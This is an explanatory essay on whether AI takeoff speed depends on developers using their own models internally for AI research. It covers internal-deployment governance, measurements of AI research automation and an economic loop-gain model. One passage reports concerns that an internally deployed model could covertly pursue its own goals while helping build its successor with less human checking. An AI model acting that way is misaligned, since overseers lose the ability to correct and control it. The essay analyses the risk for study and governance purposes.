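# Does takeoff depend on how much developers use their own AI for AI research?

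## What does it mean to say that internal use drives takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Guesses at its length range from under a year to more than a decade, and much of the disagreement is about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Some writers hold that the speed of this loop depends on how much developers use their own models for AI research. On this view, public release matters much less, and a model could drive takeoff without ever being released to customers.

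"AI research" here means scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This definition comes from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It includes collecting data, inventing training procedures, writing the code for an experiment and finding out why it crashed.

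### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Today it is nearly always a large language model, a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more text, computer code included. The companies that build such models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) spend computing power, or compute, on them in four main ways:

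- The final training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to set the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model.
- Experiments: trial runs, usually much smaller, from which researchers learn which data, network designs and training methods are worth using.
- Inference for customers. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.
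- Inference for the developer's own researchers, who ask the same model, or a newer one that nobody outside has seen, to write experiment code, hunt for bugs or filter training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Josh You's estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. On that estimate, the other 90 per cent went to experiments, which here include any training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to research inference.

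Both kinds of inference can run on the same chips, and the developer decides how many to use for serving customers and how many for running AI research assistants.

### Released or kept, used or not

Public release and internal research use are separate decisions, so there are four cases.

| | The developer's researchers use the model for AI research | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Feeds the loop directly, and indirectly as well | Feeds the loop only indirectly, through revenue, data and other people's research |
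| Kept inside | Feeds the loop directly | Does not feed the loop |

Toner and colleagues report that researchers often start working with new models before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and gives it only to its own research staff. A helps them run more experiments, and by summer they have found a training method that needs half the compute. They use it to build model B, which is a better research assistant than A, then repeat the process with B. This loop doesn't require any customers. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point formally. They separate the "narrow" ability to find better algorithms from the "broad" ability to do useful work in the economy, and only the narrow ability appears in their condition for algorithmic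 progress to accelerate.

Suppose the developer sells A to millions of people but bars its own researchers from using it. B then arrives only as fast as those researchers can build it with older tools. A still has some influence on B, because sales of A pay for chips, its use by customers generates data, and rival developers may use it for their own research. Cunningham and colleagues think the revenue effect is obviously already at work in AI firms, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop. If these indirect routes are strong, the claim about internal use is much weaker.

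The plainest proposal for the released-but-barred case came from the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard in June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced his thread. Howard suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. "By definition," he wrote, the frontier then does not advance. That seems too quick. The leader's staff could go on improving things with older models, and a rival that made good use of the top model might build a better one, at which point the frontier has moved and the ban passes to the rival. The leader would lose its best tool, which is a smaller effect than a standstill. (Howard does not himself want to slow the loop down. He was addressing laboratories that say they do.)

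Howard was reacting to something close to the reverse arrangement. Anthropic had just released a model, Claude Fable 5, with measures that weakened its help on requests about frontier model development. In its system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic gave the reason as "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" (quoted by Willison). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It hid them from users at first, then made them visible after criticism. The measures restricted outsiders, but by Howard's account Anthropic's own researchers could still use the company's top model for frontier work. The measures therefore narrowed one of the indirect routes, the one through rivals, without affecting the loop inside Anthropic.

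### Where the idea came from

The idea of this loop is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that even a machine that designs machines might not set off an explosion if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

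In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much labour a developer could get from AI able to do all the cognitive work of a laboratory's researchers. He called such a system AGI. A developer that had just trained one would already own the chips to run many copies. In his toy calculation, the training chips could run 40 million forward passes per second, where a forward pass is one run of the network and yields about a word of output. If the first such AI needed a thousand passes to match one second of human work, the chips would supply the labour of 40,000 people working without breaks. The laboratories had only hundreds of people advancing their best systems. Davidson said that laboratories could use all this labour to improve AI "if they choose to", and the claim about internal use depends on that condition.

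Davidson thought that, with so much labour, software progress ten times faster than in 2023 was a real possibility, fitting a decade of gains into a year, though he did not predict it. Many economists had told him that something other than thinking would limit progress, and an extreme version of their view would cap the speed-up at two or three times. He thought the best objection was the need for large computational experiments. For use inside the company, he advised giving a new model to a small fraction of employees first, measuring in randomised trials how much more they get done, and pausing if AI has doubled the pace of software progress before protective measures are ready.

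Stix and colleagues treated this concern as a question of governance in an April 2025 report from Apollo Research, which works on detecting deception in AI systems. They argued that attention had gone to how AI systems interact with the public, and they called internal deployment a "critical blind spot". They define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. They reason that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do that labour may be worth more inside the company than on the market. A company that is ahead can use the model to get further ahead, which also gives it a reason to keep the model from competitors. The internal version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than anything on sale, and no outside oversight.

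They worry most about two dangers. One is loss of control, in which a model that covertly pursues its own goals helps build its successor while the humans involved check less and less of the work. The other is that a company, or a few people in it, gains enormous power before anyone outside notices.

The report's evidence is thin, as its writers acknowledge, because companies disclose little beyond a handful of cases like the six months before GPT-4's release. They also suggest that developers may stop releasing their best models, but internal use could drive takeoff even if they don't. If a developer released every model on the day it was finished, the loop would still run as long as its researchers used the model too. Secrecy would mostly affect who finds out about the progress. Participants at the Georgetown workshop broadly agreed that scenarios of explosive progress are possible and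 worth preparing for, but they disagreed widely about how likely such progress is. Toner and colleagues warn that it could go on inside companies with few visible effects until late.

### Partial automation, full automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Arguments about the loop often run together three situations that differ a great deal.

Partial automation, in which AI does some of the work of AI research, already exists. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that internal AI tools were helping him produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Some observers think such reports show the start of Good's loop, while others think they show an improvement in office software comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

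Full automation means that AI systems drive the whole process. Forethought, a research organisation, calls AI that can do this ASARA. As an example, it imagines each human researcher at a company being replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between what AI can do and what it is used to do. AI may be able to do the research as well as people, at the same cost, while people still do it because adoption is slow or the law requires it. A limit on internal use would work by keeping AI doing less of the research than it could.

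Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. In Davidson's illustration, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results let the developer run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, so progress is accelerating even though the problems have become harder. If it takes six papers, they need three months again and the pace is unchanged. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress is slowing down. For image-recognition algorithms, Davidson reported evidence very slightly on the accelerating side, from data he called super noisy.

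In the eight-paper version, AI does all the research and the process still fizzles, so full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation is not strictly necessary either, because the definition holds the number of human researchers constant, and that number can be well above zero. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts today's feedback below the threshold, but rising.

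People often use "recursive self-improvement" for all of this, which causes confusion. Two of the paper's co-authors list the term's usages in a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The technologist Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback in which models help build better models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity gains compound (quoted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

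Newer work has not settled what counts as recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds the requirement that gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that the vocabulary covers everything from a model revising its own answer to AI conducting AI research. So two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. The METR co-authors stopped using the term in a technical sense and instead asked how strong the feedback is.

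### Two shares

Arguments about limits in particular can also go wrong by confusing the research share of AI labour with the inference share of research spending. AI labour is the work that running models do, which one can measure by the inference compute they use, adjusted for their ability. The research share is the fraction of that labour that goes to AI research rather than to customers or other work. The inference share is the fraction of a developer's AI research spending that pays for running models.

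A developer's research share of AI labour can differ from its inference share of research spending. In an invented example, a developer runs one model on 100 units of inference compute, 80 for customers and 20 for its researchers, so its research share of AI labour is 20 per cent. Its research budget is 10 billion dollars, of which 6 billion goes to experiment compute, 3 billion to salaries and 1 billion to the 20 units of research inference, so its inference share of research spending is 10 per cent.

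If the developer doubles its customer business, the research share of AI labour falls from 20 to 11 per cent, but its researchers have as much AI help as before. If it doubles its spending on experiments, the inference share of research spending falls to about 6 per cent, and the amount of AI help is again unchanged. If all its inference triples in a year, the research share stays at 20 per cent, but three times as much AI labour goes into research. A cap on the research share could therefore still allow a lot of acceleration.

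Does the speed of takeoff depend on internal research use, given that experiment compute is scarce and public products also contribute to takeoff indirectly? If so, could a limit on that use slow takeoff while training runs and commercial products continue?

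## How much AI research do the developers' own models do today?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI models now do much of the hands-on work in AI research, while people still choose the questions and judge the results. Until November 2026, there was little outside evidence that this had sped up AI progress. Then METR, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Nearly all the underlying figures come from the developers, who measure how much they use AI fairly well but are much worse at measuring its effect.

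### How much the developers use their models

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, gives the best-known figure: the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its working software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That count excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more when those are included. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

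In September 2026 Anthropic tried to cover the rest of the work too. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 the model does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

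Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how generously they rate could move the index. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but the index measures how independently Claude works, not how fast. A task that Claude leads may take as long as one that a person leads with Claude's help.

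Anthropic also counted its agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is far larger than any research staff, but the count doesn't measure how much each agent gets done.

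OpenAI measured its researchers' use of AI in both money and hours. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, at the prices outside programmers pay, and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) highlighted this more than tenfold gap. A few people seem comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly. In the chart Willison describes, median daily spending was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, and rose to roughly $600 only after July. Some of that rise could come from researchers switching to a more expensive model, since the chart tracks dollars rather than the amount of work done.

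Measuring in hours avoids the problem of prices. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

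When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Without the exact starting value, outsiders cannot tell whether agents now use a large part of OpenAI's research compute or a very small one.

### Which parts of the research the models do

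OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code dominated in January. By August every phase had grown, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text, which fits the title of "intern".

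The agents seem to be good at the kind of help that researchers used to ask of each other. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Longer tasks still need a person nearby. Among tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. (An AI classifier decided what counted as a success, and OpenAI left out the sessions where the outcome was uncertain.)

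Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave Claude models the session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The 64 per cent therefore applies only to moments when researchers had chosen poorly, but if the judge was fair, the rise over five months still suggests that the models' judgement improved.

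In April 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly 18,000 dollars of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

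Agents did much worse in a July 2026 trial by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They worked on questions from unpublished research and did the engineering themselves. The original authors rejected the results. The trial covered only two cases, so it can't support a general failure rate. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's project is plausible, because Anthropic's agents could measure their progress with a numerical score, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce an answer that experts would accept.

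### Why a faster researcher is not a faster laboratory

People who use these tools report large gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, users of the company's best internal model were reporting gains of about twelve times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

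METR gave the twelvefold figure very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the answers came from informal Slack polls and that staff had put little effort into them. METR had made a similar complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even an accurate figure of twelve would not mean that Anthropic makes progress twelve times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half for writing and fixing code and half for waiting on training runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding twelve times faster, the project still takes nearly five and a half weeks, so the gain is less than twofold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.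 Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer, but without AI, Anthropic would probably have left most of them undone, so the four-year estimate overstates how much human work Claude saved. The March poll covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, in an attempt to avoid this problem.

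### Has the pace changed?

Measuring whether AI progress has sped up requires a scale that stays usable as the tests change. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. The method assumes nothing about how ability grows with time or training compute, so any acceleration in the index comes from the scores.

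For most of 2026, the evidence suggested that AI had little effect on the pace of AI progress. Released models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen steadily since 2024. The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, says that when the scores of Anthropic's own models began rising faster with Mythos Preview, the company credited advances by human researchers.

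One reply was that the effects of using AI for research lag behind the use. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, not what it will contribute to its successors. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled between July and late August, but that increase could have contributed almost nothing to a model OpenAI had finished by then. METR had also warned, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that AI research could speed up substantially well before AI did all of it.

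METR's newer work gives this reply considerable support. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined data on training, compute and unreleased models at Anthropic, and interviewed staff. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR estimated overall that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

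METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. The baseline already included some use of AI, since researchers used coding tools during 2024 and 2025, so the comparison leaves out whatever speed-up those tools gave.

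METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included. He also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

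There are several reasons to hold the twofold figure loosely:

- The index covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in messier work.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it is.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.
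- The assessment covers one company. Nobody has published a comparable one for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the redacted details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. The company's agreement is weak confirmation, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and fast progress might please investors.

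METR's disagreement with Anthropic carries more weight, because METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

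The evidence now suggests that internal use has sped up research noticeably, at least at Anthropic. Even the bottom of METR's range is a 30 per cent faster pace. METR's interviewees said that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

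### How long models work inside before release

If developers use their best models internally for months before release, the public record will lag behind that use by about as long. The standard example used to be GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. METR's report describes three more recent examples, Anthropic models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The Indian Express reports that all three were unreleased when METR published on 5 November. By then, Model 2 had been complete for more than three months, and a stronger model had followed it.

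The end of a training run is only a rough guide to when research use begins, since staff may start with an unfinished version or wait for safety tests. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release, but developers do not routinely publish both dates, so there is no reliable industry average for the gap between them. A long gap would not prove heavy research use, since a developer may hold a model back because of cost or danger.

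### Measurements that would reveal the research share

Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen measures for tracking the automation of AI research in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). Some cover how well AI does research tasks in tests, and others cover how often people catch its mistakes or what it is allowed to do without approval. Chan and colleagues want developers to report several measures together because none captures automation perfectly. Five of the measures concern how much developers use their own AI internally and what effect that use has.

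| Measure | What the developer would report | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute it needs each year for the same test score | How much of the improvement came from AI |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their use and gains | Whether the developer as a whole moves faster |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each research activity | How much work the models do meanwhile |
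| Distribution of compute | The compute each research activity uses, internal inference included | How much inference serves customers |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research | How much of that compute runs models and how much runs experiments |

The last two measures, the capital share and the distribution of compute, would be most informative together. The hypothetical developer with a research budget of 10 billion dollars spends 6 billion on experiments and 1 billion on research inference, so its capital share is 70 per cent. Its distribution of compute would show that research inference is one seventh of that 70 per cent. From both numbers, an outsider could work out that research inference is 10 per cent of research spending. The capital share alone would not be enough, because it would rise just as much if the developer spent more on experiments instead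 of research inference.

Neither measure is enough to calculate the research share of AI labour, because that also requires knowing how much inference goes to customers. If researchers have a better model than customers do, the calculation would also need to adjust for ability, since a unit of inference then produces more work inside the company than outside.

Chan and colleagues think companies could track the capital share and the distribution of compute relatively easily, though for the distribution they would need systems that classify what each computing job is for. Because the numbers are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its research compute. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of its compute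 for AI research and about 12 per cent of its compute for AI-driven research. No developer is known to have published how it divides compute between research and serving customers.

OpenAI has given one example of how quickly compute can move between uses. On 7 August 2026 it restricted its model Astra to higher-security research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for other models. The rise made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The chips were running training and experiments rather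 than research assistants, but if a rule took away researchers' best assistant, they would probably switch to the second best in much the same way.

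## How does the strength of the feedback depend on internal use?

In the simplest economic model of the loop, the strength of the feedback is proportional to the fraction of research spending that pays for running AI researchers. Customer access to the model has no effect. The best available data, which are poor, suggest that the feedback is still too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own. The proportionality also assumes that the developer chooses its own spending, so it may not hold if a law sets that spending instead.

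### From better algorithms to better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues write the loop as equations with three main quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by half, A doubles. The compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
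- Capability, C, is what the finished model can do.
- Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one number.

They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of improvement, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the duplication the stepping-on-toes effect and the growing difficulty of finding ideas the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. As A rises, effort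 has to keep rising to hold that rate steady.

The rest of the argument uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. For example, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so driving 1 per cent faster makes the distance about 2 per cent longer, and the elasticity is 2.

Now suppose A rises by 1 per cent. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent. But the same training compute now produces a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which raises the growth rate. To find the size of this second effect, multiply the response of capability to efficiency by the response of effort to capability, and then by λ. Progress accelerates if the result is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the loop gain:

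loop gain = (λ/β) × (response of R to C) × (response of C to A)

The acceleration sustains itself when the loop gain is above 1. The first factor, λ/β, is the return to research. If effort rises by 1 per cent and stays there, A can rise λ/β per cent further before growth falls back to its old rate.

A loop gain below 1 still speeds up AI progress. If it is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.4 per cent, which leads to another 0.16 per cent, and so on to a total of about 1.7 per cent. By this arithmetic, a developer that keeps adding staff and experiment compute at a steady rate would eventually progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would without the loop. Weakening the loop could therefore slow AI progress noticeably even if runaway acceleration would never have happened.

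### Where the inference share comes in

How much research effort responds to capability is the hardest of the three factors to measure. Researchers could try to measure it directly by studying how much each new model speeds up whole research projects. Cunningham and colleagues also derive it from spending, and internal use is part of that calculation.

In this model, the number of AI researchers is K × C^γ. K is research inference, the compute that runs the AI researchers, and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Effort therefore responds γ times as strongly to capability as to the number of AI researchers.

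To find that last response, they assume that the developer divides its budget so as to get the most research for its money. The last dollar must then buy the same amount of research wherever it goes, since otherwise the developer would move it. Take the invented developer with a research budget of 10 billion dollars, of which 1 billion pays for research inference. Raising research inference by 1 per cent costs 10 million dollars. That is a thousandth of the budget, so it adds a thousandth, or 0.1 per cent, to research effort. The elasticity is 0.1, the same as the inference share of research spending, S_K. Therefore:

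response of R to C = γ × S_K

In this model, doubling S_K, the inference share of research spending, doubles the loop gain. If S_K is zero, there is no loop, however capable the models are. Public release does not appear in the formula, though it would affect the loop in the richer version of the model, where sales pay for more compute. The size of the budget does not appear either, so a developer that doubles its spending on everything keeps the same S_K and the same loop gain.

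### What the numbers give

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips for experiments had each been roughly tripling every year. A return of 1 is like the six-paper case in Davidson's illustration, in which the problems get harder exactly as fast as the workforce grows.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that the response of capability to efficiency is 6.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency therefore adds 0.065 points, and a tripling adds about seven. The middle factor becomes the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. For the loop gain to reach 1, that increase must be 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research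 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9 per cent per point. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The index then rose 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over those points, that is 9 per cent per point, which makes the loop gain a little under 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

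But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised output by only 50 per cent in total, each of the last eight would have had to raise it by about 13 per cent for output to reach four times its starting level, and 13 per cent is not far from the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

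The other route to the middle factor needs a value for γ. Cunningham and colleagues take 0.15 to 0.3 from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). That paper studies techniques that let a developer use less compute to train a model and more to run it, or the reverse, such as making the model reason at length before it answers. It found that a developer could save about a factor of ten in training compute by using ten to a hundred times as much inference compute. A factor of ten in training compute is worth about 15 points on the index. Setting 15 points equal to ten or a hundred times as many AI researchers gives a γ of 0.15 or 0.3. One more point is then worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more of them.

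The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, provides a newer check in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On a test of graduate-level science questions, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to match a score that the larger model reached with 111,300. MIRI calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fall inside the older range. However, answering science questions differs from doing AI research, and MIRI notes that the trade-off has limits. Where no number of weaker copies can match one stronger model, γ would be much higher than 0.3.

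The table below applies simple arithmetic to the paper's values, with the return to research at 1 and the capability response at 6.5.

| Inference share of research spending (S_K) | Loop gain if γ = 0.15 | Loop gain if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

If γ is 0.3, the loop sustains itself once the share of the developer's research budget spent on inference, S_K, passes about 51 per cent. Lowering γ to 0.15 raises that threshold to 103 per cent, so the loop can never sustain itself.

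The two ways of estimating the middle factor don't agree well. If γ × S_K is 0.09, then S_K must be between 30 and 60 per cent. But elsewhere in the calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that S_K is still low compared with the shares for salaries and experiments.

A likely explanation is that the 9 per cent measures gains in labour, which is only part of what goes into research. The figure comes from gains that engineers reported in their own work. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. S_K would then be 10 to 19 per cent, which is easier to believe, and the loop gain would be about 0.2.

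OpenAI's spending figures are another hint about S_K. If the median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day and the top tenth each use more than $7,000, the average must be at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over a working year. That is significant relative to a salary, although OpenAI presumably pays less for its own inference than customers do. Outsiders can't calculate a share from this without knowing the cost of experiments.

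The return to research is just as open to challenge. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. That would make the return about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 0.15 to 0.07, so 9 per cent per point would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to coding inference suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the return for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their ranges extended both below and above 1, and they found serious problems in the data on both research inputs and outputs.

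In their note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, which seems right. The calibration gives a useful list of what to measure and weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, but it can't show how far below.

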